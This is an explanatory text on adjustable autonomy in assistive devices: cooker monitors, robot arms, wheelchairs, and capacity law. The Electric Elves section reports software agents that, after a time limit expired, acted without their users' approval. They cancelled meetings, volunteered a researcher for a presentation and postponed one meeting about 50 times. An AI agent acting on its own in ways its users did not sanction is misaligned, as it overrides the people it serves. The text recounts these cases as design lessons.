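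If a question goes unanswered, the monitor should do whatever would be best if it could not ask. With these values of F and M, that means cutting the power when p is above 0.17 and leaving it on otherwise. The same rule leads to a different action for a feeding robot about to move a fork to someone's mouth, because a wrong move could hurt the diner, while a missed one only delays a bite. If F is 20 and M is 2, the robot should treat silence as a yes only when p is above 0.91, so in practice it should wait.

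A missing reply is also evidence, because a cook standing at the stove will usually answer and one who has fallen asleep will not. Suppose p is 0.10, and questions go unanswered three times in four when the pan needs switching off but only one time in four when it does not. Overall, 30% of questions still get no reply, but an unanswered question raises p from 0.10 to 0.25, which is high enough to justify cutting the power. The inference would be wrong for a cook who is hard of hearing and misses the question while stirring the pan.

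LookOut treated silence as a no. If the user ignored its question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This is sensible for a calendar, because the user can click an icon to get the same service later. It is not sensible for an abandoned pan, because help can't be put off in the same way.

"Never act without asking" is therefore ambiguous. A cook who chooses this setting may mean "never without a question", which treats silence as a yes, or "never without a yes", which treats silence as a no. These meanings correspond to levels 6 and 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At p = 0.9, cutting the power at once has an expected loss of 0.4. Asking first raises the loss to 1.12 if silence counts as a yes, a modest increase for giving the cook a say, but to 6.4 if silence counts as a no. The installer needs to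 find out which meaning the cook intends.

All these figures assume that any replies are correct, as do Banerjee and colleagues for diners choosing how the robot should pick up food. If one reply in ten is wrong, whichever answer is correct, the cost of asking becomes 1.4 + 1.6p even when every question gets a reply. The range of p in which asking has the lowest cost then shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.46. If more than about 35% of replies are wrong, asking never has the lowest cost. For a cook with dementia, this share may vary from day to day and between morning and evening, so one rule may not always suit. Even if someone's answers have a low value in this calculation, that does not give anyone the right to stop asking them.

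### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were office assistants used by a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. Each member of the group had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered its user to give presentations, and ordered lunch. Every day, some of the agents' questions went unanswered. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the researchers' first rule for these agents failed and what they replaced it with.

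The first version learned its rules from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what they wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (sets of branching yes-or-no tests), one to choose the action and the other to determine whether to consult the user first.

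Early tests went well, but when the rules told Friday to consult its user, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in a meeting room while an agent waited for a reply from somebody who was not at their desk. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday acted by itself after five minutes without an answer. This caused new problems:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
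- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, after another overgeneralisation and another expired time limit.

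Under the time limit, the system acted if the user didn't reply, however serious a mistake would be. The limit also didn't vary with how long users take to reply. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one with a handheld device. Under their simple model, in which a reply is equally likely at every moment, about 37% of questions sent to a workstation would still be unanswered after five minutes, compared with about 92% of those sent to a handheld device.

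### Planning what to do if nobody answers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the learned rules with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. In these steps, an agent may hand the decision to a person, wait a certain time, take the decision back, or change the arrangements to gain time. For example, an agent might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again, and then decide by itself.

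To compare strategies, they estimated how good each party's decision was likely to be, how soon a reply might come, how the loss from waiting grew, and how much was lost by a postponement. An agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the benefit of having the person decide. This rule gives a reason for the length of a countdown, which the five-minute limit lacked.

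The best sequence, the one with the highest expected value in their model, depended on the situation. The units of these values have no meaning outside the model.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

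Asking and then waiting indefinitely had a negative value in every case. Postponing helped most when a reply was moderately likely, because extra time does not help if the user is about to answer anyway or will never answer.

The agents chose their actions with a Markov decision process, a method for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. It calculated the best action for each of 2,800 combinations of circumstances, such as the user's location and the time left before the meeting. It also set a prohibitive penalty for a fourth postponement, which prevented another run of 50 postponements.

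Users could add their own limits. Some forbade their agents to move meetings into the lunch hour, and others required them to ask in certain circumstances. The planner then found the best strategy that obeyed these limits. Together, the users supplied ten limits, which ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 possible states in one version of the planner but still left many strategies to choose from. No individual was able or willing to supply that many. Most people may only be able to set a few firm limits and leave everything else to a calculated rule.

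Between June and December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the earlier disasters, and its remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the users included the designers, and nobody compared the old and new versions under the same conditions. Some users also changed their own behaviour, arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) draws lessons from the project about adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms.

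A cooker monitor probably does not need a planner with thousands of states. Scerri and colleagues found that three lines of code could replace the planner for one decision, choosing who would present at a meeting, because circumstances varied so little. With this code, the agent waited for a person's decision and then acted, and it closed the bidding at nearly the same time as it had with the planner.

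The monitor can also turn the heat down to allow more time for a reply. Suppose the penalty for this is 1 if the cook was minding the pan, since the stew takes longer, and 4 if the pan was abandoned, since somebody still has to deal with it. After an unanswered question, turning the heat down then has the lowest expected penalty when p, the probability that the pan was abandoned, is between about 0.06 and 0.43. Above that range, the monitor should switch the heat off. A sensible sequence might be to ask, turn the heat down after a minute without a reply, ask again more loudly, and then switch the heat off.

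### When the probability is wrong

The rule depends on p being well calibrated, meaning that when the monitor puts p at 0.8, the pan needs switching off about 80% of the time. If the true figure is 40%, the monitor still cuts the power each time, at an average cost of 2.4, when a question would have cost 1. Underestimates can be worse. If the monitor puts p at 0.04 when the true figure is 0.30, it does nothing, at an average cost of 6.

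In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) show that uncalibrated probabilities can make a threshold calculated from the costs of false alarms and missed opportunities perform worse than a fixed one. They tested language-model assistants that follow someone's work and decide when to offer help. With uncalibrated probabilities, a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 81 out of 100 on a measure that combines catching the right moments with avoiding false alarms, while the calculated threshold scored 47. The calculated threshold made the assistant much more reluctant to offer help, which should have reduced the proportion of unwanted offers. That proportion instead rose from 28% to 40%, which suggests that the probabilities were at fault.

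A version with special training and calibrated probabilities scored 87. Most of the improvement came from the training, since calibrating the trained model's probabilities only reduced unwanted offers from 25% to 23%. Fu and colleagues warn that the calibration may no longer hold after a large change in conditions. For a cooker monitor, a new hob or a move to another kitchen might be a large enough change.

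Checking calibration at home is slow. If the true figure is 80%, there is still a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten such alerts will be justified, so ten alerts are too few to reveal a moderate error. Also, once the monitor has cut the power, it may be impossible to tell whether the cook was about to return. LookOut had a mode in which it only displayed a mark when it would otherwise have acted. A cooker monitor could spend its first weeks in a similar mode, sounding its ordinary warnings and logging when it would have cut the power, while the cook or a relative notes which of those cuts would have been justified. Until somebody has done this, a plain rule such as "ask after ten minutes of high heat with no movement" may be safer than a calculated one.

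### When someone else bears the costs

The formula has one F, one M and one q, as though all the consequences fell on one person. In a household, they fall on different people. The cook loses the stew, the neighbours share the risk of fire, and whoever receives the question is interrupted.

Suppose the daughter supplies the numbers. The stew is not hers, so she puts F at 1, the same as a question. She worries about her father, so she puts M at 40. Asking is then never worthwhile, and the monitor should cut the power whenever p is above 0.024. Her father minds losing his dinner and puts F at 8 and M at 20. On his numbers, the monitor should ask when p is between 0.05 and 0.875. At p = 0.1, when the pan is fine nine times out of ten, the monitor would ask if it used his numbers but cut the power if it used hers.

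Sending the questions to the daughter's phone causes a different problem. If she is busy at work and q rises to 3, the monitor asks less and acts sooner, so her father loses more stews because of her workload. The agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times made a similar error, since its rule left out how the delays affected the other attendees. The later planner included that effect, but the designers had to estimate it.

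The cook cannot decide the neighbours' share of M for them either. Fu and colleagues recommend firm safety limits that prevent such a rule from suppressing a critical warning. In a block of flats, the smoke alarm should sound however much the cook dislikes interruptions.

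## Finding a starting level with the user

Thresholds for asking and acting suit a cooker monitor, but not a robot arm under shared control. The arm continuously combines the user's joystick command with its own, so somebody has to decide how much weight each command gets. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a survey of such systems, notes that too little help leaves the user with a lot of work, while too much can erode their sense of control.

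In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had users choose the weights by trying several levels and asking for changes. The manufacturer could instead fix the weights, or software could search for the ones that finish a task fastest. A user can recognise a good level without a formula for what they want from a robotic arm, and the researchers argued that nobody can write a complete one, because those wants include comfort, independence and satisfaction as well as speed.

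### How the arm combines two commands

In Gopinath and colleagues' system, the arm's movement at each moment is

command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command.

The number α (alpha) is the robot's share. At 0 the user drives the arm alone, and at 1 the robot does. The share changes during a movement, because it depends on how confident the robot is that it has guessed which object the user wants. Three numbers govern it:

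- θ1 is the confidence below which the robot gives no help.
- θ2 is the confidence at which help reaches its ceiling.
- θ3 is the ceiling, the largest share the robot ever takes.

Between θ1 and θ2, α rises in a straight line, so α = θ3 × (confidence − θ1) / (θ2 − θ1).

Confidence is a weighted sum of how well the user's command agrees with the command the robot would give to reach an object, and how near the gripper is to that object. Nearness is calculated as e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. When several objects are on the table, the robot calculates a confidence for each and helps the user reach the one with the highest.

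Suppose agreement and nearness have equal weight, both commands have a length of 1, and the gripper is 70 centimetres from a cup. The user pushes the joystick 60 degrees away from the robot's route to the cup. Agreement is then the cosine of 60 degrees, which is 0.5, and nearness is e^(−0.7), also about 0.5, so confidence is 0.5. With θ = (0.3, 0.7, 0.6), α is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.30, and the arm moves 17 degrees closer to the robot's route than the user's push. If the user is still pushing 60 degrees off the route at 20 centimetres from the cup, α rises to 0.54. If the user pushes directly away from the cup, confidence falls to zero and the arm follows only the user's command.

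This confidence is a score, not a calibrated probability, and it depends on the user's aim. If a weak or shaky hand pushes the joystick 90 degrees off the route from 70 centimetres away, agreement is zero and confidence drops to 0.25. That is below θ1, so the user gets no help when their aim is worst. Lowering θ1 would change this, but an installer who knows only that the user wants "more help" could easily raise the ceiling instead, which would have no effect here.

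### Saying "more" and "less"

In the pilot study, users said "more", "less", "a little more" or "a little less", and an operator changed these numbers for them. At first, a plain "more" lowered θ1 and θ2 by 0.1 each and raised θ3 by 0.1. In the example, θ becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0.7). At a confidence of 0.5, α is then 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.4, or about 0.53, and the arm turns 32 degrees towards the robot's route instead of 17. If the user reversed direction, for example by asking for less right after asking for more, the step size halved, which kept the level from swinging back and forth.

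The table gives the robot's share at five levels of confidence, using the mapping that Gopinath and colleagues published. Each request starts from the original setting.

| Confidence | Original setting | After "more" | After "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The same word therefore has different effects at different points in a movement. "More" adds 0.25 to the robot's share at a confidence of 0.6 but only 0.10 at 0.8. "Less" reduces help when the robot is confident but slightly increases it when the robot is unsure, because the published mapping lowers θ1 for both "less" and "more". If a user asks for less help because the arm drifts towards the wrong object early in a reach, the drift could get worse. The user should repeat the whole movement after each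 change, and the installer should record all three numbers as well as the request.

### What the pilot found

Seventeen people took part, four of them men with spinal cord injuries in the neck. The other 13 were uninjured, with an average age of 26. In one task, each person used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a mug or a box. In the other, they used it to put a spoon into one of two bowls. A joystick controls only two or three directions at once, so users had to keep switching which of the arm's movements it controlled.

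Before each task, participants tried the arm with no help and with low, medium and high help. They then asked for changes until they were satisfied, which took 10 minutes on average and never more than 15. They started from the medium level for the first task, and from the level they had chosen in the first task for the second. The researchers then timed three trials at each of the low, high and chosen levels.

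All 17 participants settled on a level. Each did two tasks, which made 34 rounds of customising. In 7 rounds, the chosen level was slower than the high level by at least one standard error (a measure of how much an average varies by chance), and in 14 it needed more switches of joystick mode. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not simply minimising time or effort, since they had already tried a level that did better on both.

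The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because averages over only three trials at each level vary a good deal. Even if the chosen and high levels were equally fast, the chosen one would come out slower by a standard error in about one round in six to one in four, or roughly six to nine of the 34. If both levels needed the same number of mode switches on average, the chosen level would come out higher in a little under half the rounds, allowing for ties, which is consistent with the 14 of 34 observed.

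When customising the assistance for the second task, the uninjured users lowered it and their performance got worse, while the four injured users raised it and their performance improved. Both shifts were statistically significant, and the order of the tasks varied between people, so a harder second task is unlikely to explain them. The uninjured users may have wanted to do more of the work once they had learned the joystick. A designer who had tested only uninjured people would have concluded that users want less help as they gain experience, but these four injured users wanted more.

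Gopinath and colleagues also report that customising closed the gap between the groups. Injured users were significantly slower than uninjured users with no help, low help and high help (p = 0.027 for high help), but not at the levels they chose (p = 0.096). They call the two groups' performance at the chosen levels "statistically equivalent", but the lack of a significant difference does not show equivalence, just as the lack of a significant preference in the feeding experiment did not show that diners had none. With one average per person, a comparison of four people with 13 would detect a true gap of one standard deviation only a little more than a third of the time. The gap may also have narrowed because the uninjured users chose levels that slowed them down.

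To show that two things are equal, researchers have to choose the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data to show that the true difference is smaller. Gopinath and colleagues set no such margin, but Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, a study of a motorised hip brace. Eleven uninjured people adjusted the timing of the brace's pushes while walking on a treadmill. The researchers then shifted the preferred timings slightly and tested whether the energy saved stayed within 5 percentage points of the saving at the preferred setting. It did for all but two of the shifts.

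### Three weeks with one mode

A session of an hour and a half is too short to show what people think of a robotic arm once they can drive it well. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), Kim, Hazlett and colleagues trained ten people with spinal cord injuries on an arm called the UCF-MANUS, in three weekly sessions of one to two hours. On average, the participants were 41 years old and had lived with their injuries for 17 years. They used the arm to fetch six household objects, such as a juice bottle and a toothpaste box, from a shelf at counter height and another near the floor.

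*Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients* (Kim and Behal, 2009) randomly assigned users to a manual or an automatic mode. In the manual mode, they moved and turned the gripper with an 18-button panel. In the automatic mode, they clicked on the object in a camera image, sometimes after centring it, and the arm fetched it.

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) reported in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* that the automatic group needed far fewer clicks and was faster at first, but the manual group improved so much that the two groups' times were comparable by the end. The lab's own account, *Clinical Activities* (Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF), adds that the manual group caught up on the counter-height shelf but stayed slower on the low one. Across both groups, users improved more between the second and third weeks than between the first and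 second. A comparison after one session would have underestimated the manual mode.

At the end, participants rated the arm's effect on their lives on a scale from −3 to +3. The averages were 2.19 in the manual group and 2.00 in the automatic group. Kim and colleagues had expected the automatic mode, which was faster and easier, to satisfy people more, but they concluded that users perceived the manual mode as better. However, the difference of 0.19 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.67 in the automatic group. If each group had five people, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. The results also varied across the parts of the rating, with the manual group scoring higher on competence and adaptability but lower on self-esteem.

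In the study, people were not clearly more satisfied when they had much less work to do. This does not show that they preferred the manual mode, because nobody chose a mode, and someone can be highly satisfied with one mode and still like the other more. In exit interviews, users said they could benefit from the automation and also liked being in charge in the manual mode.

Satisfaction was also more closely tied to performance in the automatic group. People in that group who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.9, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), while the link in the manual group was weak, at −0.3. Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. Kim and Behal suggest that the automatic mode was not as fast and convenient as its users had expected. With so few people in each group, one unhappy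 user could account for much of the stronger correlation. Still, both explanations suggest that a user may turn down help because this particular robot's help is disappointing, and might accept more from a better one.

### A dial for the amount of help

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, by Collier, Narayan and Admoni, describes a robot arm that used the same kind of blend, but the user set α with a dial instead of the robot's confidence determining it. The user could turn the dial before or during a movement. The joystick also controlled the arm's speed, so even with α at 1, when the robot alone chose the direction, the arm moved only while the user was pushing the stick.

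The 24 participants came from a university's research pool, and 83% were 30 or younger. The first test measured how well they could perceive a difference in α. When two movements differed by 0.1, most people judged them equal. At 0.2, most answered correctly. So if an installer changes α by 0.1 and the user reports no difference, the change may have been too small to feel. Gopinath and colleagues had changed several parameters at once to make each adjustment easier to notice.

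Participants then grasped a bottle and a golf ball on a tee, in eight trials each. The dial started at 0.5 every time. Of the 192 trials, 103 had an average α at or close to 0.5, 39 were around 1 and 9 were at 0. In 128 trials, nobody touched the dial after the movement began, and participants made a noticeable change in only 30. The researchers suggest that using the dial while steering took too much attention, and that the starting value may have biased people towards it.

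The cluster of trials around 0.5 therefore has at least two possible explanations. People may have wanted equal shares, or they may have found the default acceptable and left it alone. Starting some people at 0.2 and others at 0.8 would have separated the two. Schäfer and colleagues had a similar problem with their hip brace, where some participants explored only one side of the starting value for a given timing. They recommend that future studies of unguided tuning start people at random values. Even so, most participants moved one of the brace's timings far from its starting value.

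### Help and the sense of agency

Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Collier and colleagues measured it by asking people questions such as whether the arm moved as if it were obeying their will. Scores fell as α rose and as the arm's path became shorter and more efficient, with a correlation of 0.52 between agency and path length. In some trials with a high α, however, the path was nearly ideal and the person's score was still better than neutral.

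More help can sometimes increase the feeling of control. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) cites experiments in which people controlled a system with unpredictable delays or other disturbances. When assistance improved their performance, they reported a greater sense of agency, even if they knew about the assistance. The effect may disappear when people already feel in control without help. Most of Collier and colleagues' participants could probably steer a joystick well. Someone whose hand often fails to do what they intend might feel more in control of a robot arm when it helps them reach the cup. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to people with disabilities.

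The feeling of control also depends on who determines the machine's behaviour. In their survey of household robots, Yang and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, the sense of agency they would expect to have with each of the four robots. The table gives the ratings predicted by the researchers' statistical model of the answers.

| Robot | Does it act by itself? | Who programs or drives it | Predicted sense of agency |
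|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by the user | No | The user | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | Yes | The user | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a professional | No | The professional | 1.4 |

The robot that the user had taught scored a full point higher than the fully autonomous one, although both act by themselves. If the same holds for assistance levels, a user might feel more in control at a high level they had found themselves than at the same level chosen by an installer. That would be a reason to set the level with the user even when the installer could guess it. But other differences in the robots' descriptions could also have affected the ratings. Users could take over the taught robot with a controller if they disliked what it did, and the autonomous one could start jobs without a command. Participants had also only read descriptions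 and watched a short video, so they were predicting how they would feel.

Of the four robots, some participants ranked the one they would drive themselves lower because they doubted they could control it well. For playing a board game with an ill mother or feeding the dog, most still put the robot they would drive first, but they disagreed about whether a professional operator or an autonomous robot should come second. People who distrusted outside operators consistently preferred the robot they had taught.

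### Whether choosing less help means that less is better

The evidence that users want less help than engineers offer is weaker than later papers suggest, so it gives installers little reason to start low. Collier and colleagues cite Gopinath's pilot as a case of people rejecting the best-performing level, but the counts could be due to chance. They also describe the UCF-MANUS participants as comparing two modes, when each person was assigned to only one. They say the diners in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' feeding experiment tended to prefer options that required more effort and gave more control, but that experiment found no significant preference. In Collier and colleagues' own study, four times as many trials were near full help as at no help.

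Other results point more to varied preferences than to a general wish for less automation. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that six of its twelve participants preferred an assisted mode, five preferred manual control and one had no preference. PsyPost's *brain controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload* describes an experiment with robots controlled by brain signals, in which participants rated full automation the easiest to use but felt less in control of it. Whether those participants seemed to want more or less help would depend on whether researchers asked about ease of use or control.

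Even a clear choice in a laboratory may not last. A person who enjoys driving a robot arm for an hour, while it is new, might not want to do it at every meal. Ratings also change as people get used to a device. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization* (2026), a pilot study of a robot that guides people's legs while they walk, participants found the last trial more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever walking pattern the robot used. The study found no difference in ratings between personalised and standard patterns. If a person tries low help first and high help last, they may choose high help only because they have relaxed by then.

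Few studies have questioned people who live with a robotic arm. Chung, Styler and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Assistance in Action*, interviewed 11 owners of wheelchair-mounted arms, who had used them for 3.2 years on average. Even with that experience, the owners differed in how much automation they used. Five used stored positions, a simple form of automation in which the arm moves to a saved place at the press of a button. One used these to reach an itch on the head or adjust a shoulder. Another owner had tried stored positions and stopped using them.

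A short trial can make manual control look better than it is, because it leaves out the fatigue of operating an arm all day. It can also make manual control look worse than it is, because it leaves out the gains from weeks of practice, as the UCF-MANUS users' progress shows. An installer cannot correct for these errors by adjusting every user's chosen level by the same amount, because the size of each error, and so the direction of the net error, will differ from person to person.

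Testing on uninjured people is a separate problem. A healthy student doesn't need the help and loses only a few seconds when a grasp fails. Collier and colleagues even told participants that time did not matter. Someone who cannot pick up a cup any other way may have to wait for a carer after the same failure. Gopinath's two groups changed in opposite directions, which suggests that injured and uninjured users do differ, but the injured group had only four people.

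Finally, even a lasting preference for less help would not prove that less help is better for the person, because that depends on what counts as better. A lower level of help might preserve skill and give satisfaction, or it might leave someone too tired to do anything after breakfast. These studies measured times, clicks, paths and ratings over periods from an hour to three weeks, which is too short to tell. A therapist who sets the fastest level because it is fastest likewise assumes that speed is what the person needs. The user's choice is good evidence of what they value at the moment, so it deserves more weight than task speed, but it does not measure their long-term interest.

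### Running the session

An installer can guard against several of these problems without special equipment. The user should first practise driving the arm with no help, so that they do not choose a high level only because the joystick is unfamiliar. Next, they should try the highest safe level so that they know the range. They can then ask for changes and repeat a real task after each one, such as picking up their own cup from their own table.

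Each change should be large enough for the user to feel. If the installer can set α directly, steps of about 0.2 are a sensible start, and the installer can narrow the range by halving the step whenever the user switches between wanting more help and wanting less. Steps below 0.1 are of little use because many people cannot tell such levels apart. If the system uses confidence thresholds, the installer should watch where in the movement the user wants help. Someone who struggles to aim at the start of a reach may need a lower θ1, while someone who struggles only in the last few centimetres may need a higher ceiling.

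The search should run twice, once from a low level and once from a high one. Suppose a user stops at 0.5 when starting from 0.2, and at 0.6 when starting from 0.8. These results are close enough to suggest a real preference. If the same user stops at 0.3 and 0.7, the starting points probably determined the results, and any level in between may be acceptable. The installer can then choose a level in that range based on other factors, such as how tiring each one is. Each search takes 10 minutes, so both fit into one visit, although a person who tires easily may need a second appointment.

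A later visit is worthwhile in any case, because people who controlled the UCF-MANUS manually were still improving in their third week. At both visits, the installer should ask why the user prefers the level they picked. A user who says "I like doing it myself" has a good reason to stay at a low level, but one who says "It keeps going for the wrong cup" is complaining about the robot's guesses and should try the higher levels again once someone has fixed that fault.

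## Deciding who may change the setting

A user may need two visits to find the right level, and anyone who can open the settings menu can change that level in seconds. For a cooker monitor with a phone app, that could be the cook, his daughter, a paid carer, the installer or the manufacturer. They know different things about the cook and the device, and they do not all benefit from the same level.

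### What each person knows and stands to gain

| Person | Knows most about | May gain from a higher level | May gain from a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own habits and what the activity is worth to them | Less effort, and protection when tired | Control, practice and privacy |
| Family caregiver | Past habits and recent near misses | Fewer worries and visits | Fewer complaints about the device |
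| Paid carer | How the task goes on an ordinary day | Time for other work | Less equipment to supervise |
| Clinician | The condition and its likely course | Fewer injuries to answer for | A patient who keeps up a skill |
| Installer | What the device can do in this home | Less to explain to the user | Fewer call-outs after wrong actions |
| Manufacturer | Faults across many homes | A stronger selling point | Less blame when the device acts wrongly |

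Relatives often have a personal stake in the choice. Langmann (2025), in *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology*, reviewed 23 publications on older people living at home. Several described families and carers pressing an older person to use a device, often to ease their own minds. Informal carers also seemed to expect more emotional relief from the technology than the older people did. A daughter's account of three burnt pans is good evidence of the risk, but herWish for the "act" setting is partly about her own peace of mind.

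More automation can also mean more work for a relative. In *Adopting assistive technologies for the support and care of people*, Palmdorf, Gruschka and colleagues (2026) interviewed people with mild dementia and those close to them. One relative, who already had to "think for two people", expected that monitoring a robot as well would be too much.

### Divided control on a powered wheelchair

Powered wheelchairs have long divided control among several people. The controller stores limits on speed, acceleration, braking and turning, usually grouped into profiles for places such as indoors and outdoors. The usual arrangement is as follows, though details vary by model.

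| Person | What they can usually change | How they reach it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The profile, and the speed within it | Buttons or a dial by the joystick |
| Attendant | Speed and direction while they are driving | A second joystick at the back, if fitted |
| Therapist or dealer | Each profile's limits, the joystick's sensitivity and the filtering of tremor | A handheld programmer, or software with an access key |
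| Manufacturer | Motor and battery limits, and the values that dealers may enter | Factory-level software |

Suppose a therapist limits the indoor profile to between 1 and 3 km/h, and the user's dial has five positions that set the top speed in steps of 0.5 km/h. The user can slow down for a crowded room without asking anyone, and an accidental turn of the dial cannot raise the chair's top speed above 3 km/h. But if the therapist has not set up an outdoor profile, a user who needs 5 km/h to cross a road in time has to wait for an appointment.

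Someone who has the access key can change a limit, but does not necessarily have the right to decide what it should be. A therapist may have good reasons for a speed limit, such as the user's poor eyesight or a chair that tips on slopes, and a service that lends the chair may set conditions. The user should still know what the limit is, why it is there and whom to ask for a change.

A cooker monitor could divide control similarly. The manufacturer would fix the smoke alarm so that nobody can silence it from the menu. The cook and an occupational therapist would agree on a range of settings, say from "ask" to "act" with a countdown of 30 seconds to three minutes, and the cook could choose any setting within it. His daughter could propose a change from her phone, which would take effect once he accepted it. A paid carer could pause the monitor while cooking, but not change its level. Permission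 to see the log would be separate, because a record of when someone cooks also shows when they get up and whether they skipped lunch.

Whoever sets the range of available levels can take a decision away from the user without changing the setting. If the cook wants warnings only but the range starts at "ask", whoever set the range has already overruled him. The law on deciding for other people therefore applies to the range as well as to the level chosen within it.

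### Capacity for one setting at a time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to presume that a person has the capacity to make decisions. Nobody may treat them as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help them have failed. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in that person's best interests, and must first consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the same purpose.

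Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if they lack any one of four abilities: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating the decision. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. A blink for yes or no counts as communication, which matters for users of feeding robots who cannot speak or point. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not.

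The government's notes on the Act, *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Commentary on Sections*, call this a functional test because it looks at how the person makes the decision. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor a choice that alarms the family is enough to show that someone lacks capacity. Suppose the father wants his cooker monitor set to "ask", with silence counting as a no. He needs to understand that the pan will stay hot if he falls asleep and misses the question. If he can explain this in his own words and says he would rather take the risk than lose his stews, he has made a decision that the Act protects. If a neighbour woke him in a smoky kitchen yesterday and he insists that he never falls asleep, there is reason to doubt that he can use the information. He would then need a proper assessment, because many people with capacity also deny that they doze off.

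Capacity is also specific to a particular decision at a particular time. Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* gives the example of a person with advanced dementia who can decide what to eat that day but not whether to refuse resuscitation. A single device can involve both kinds of decision. A diner may be able to choose yoghurt over melon but not to weigh the risk of larger mouthfuls after a choking episode. The Act applies the same test to serious decisions as to minor ones, but the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice, so a serious decision usually involves more to understand.

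This is another reason for an installer to avoid using a single setting. If one setting governs both the choice of food and the size of each mouthful, an assessor has to check that the diner understands the risk of choking before letting them change it. A diner who doesn't understand that risk then also loses control over choices they can manage, such as whether to have yoghurt. Separate settings would let them keep that control.

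The European Court of Human Rights has criticised all-or-nothing treatment of legal capacity. In *Nikolyan v Armenia* (2019), summarised in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026), a man had lost his legal capacity entirely. The court found a violation of his right to respect for private life, and objected that the law allowed only full capacity or none, with no intermediate measures. An app with one administrator account for the daughter and no access for her father takes the same all-or-nothing approach on a much smaller scale.

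Friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward daily decisions, while harder ones may need a professional, according to Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. This is practical, since changing the volume of a warning shouldn't require a doctor's visit. But the daughter who wants the monitor to act without asking may also be the person judging whether her father has the capacity to refuse. Palmdorf and colleagues found that relatives often rated a person's ability with technology lower than the person did. Their study had no independent measure of who was right, so neither view should settle the question. When a decision has serious consequences, someone with less at stake should assess the person's capacity.

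### Best interests, or will and preferences

If the father lacks capacity for the decision about the shut-off, his daughter does not gain authority to make it simply by being his daughter. A substitute decision-maker is someone with authority to make a decision for a person who lacks capacity for it, such as an attorney the father appointed earlier or a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection. For everyday care, the Act also protects a carer who reasonably believes that the person lacks capacity and that the step is in their best interests. Medical Protection's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* therefore lists the person giving day-to-day care as a likely decision-maker, alongside clinicians, attorneys and deputies.

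The Act does not define best interests, but it requires the decision-maker to consider all the relevant circumstances, including the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether they are likely to regain capacity. The decision-maker must also encourage the person to take part as far as possible. The father's lifelong pride in his cooking therefore counts, even if he can no longer follow an explanation of the countdown. His daughter's lost sleep is not a reason in itself, but it becomes relevant if, without her help, he would have to leave home.

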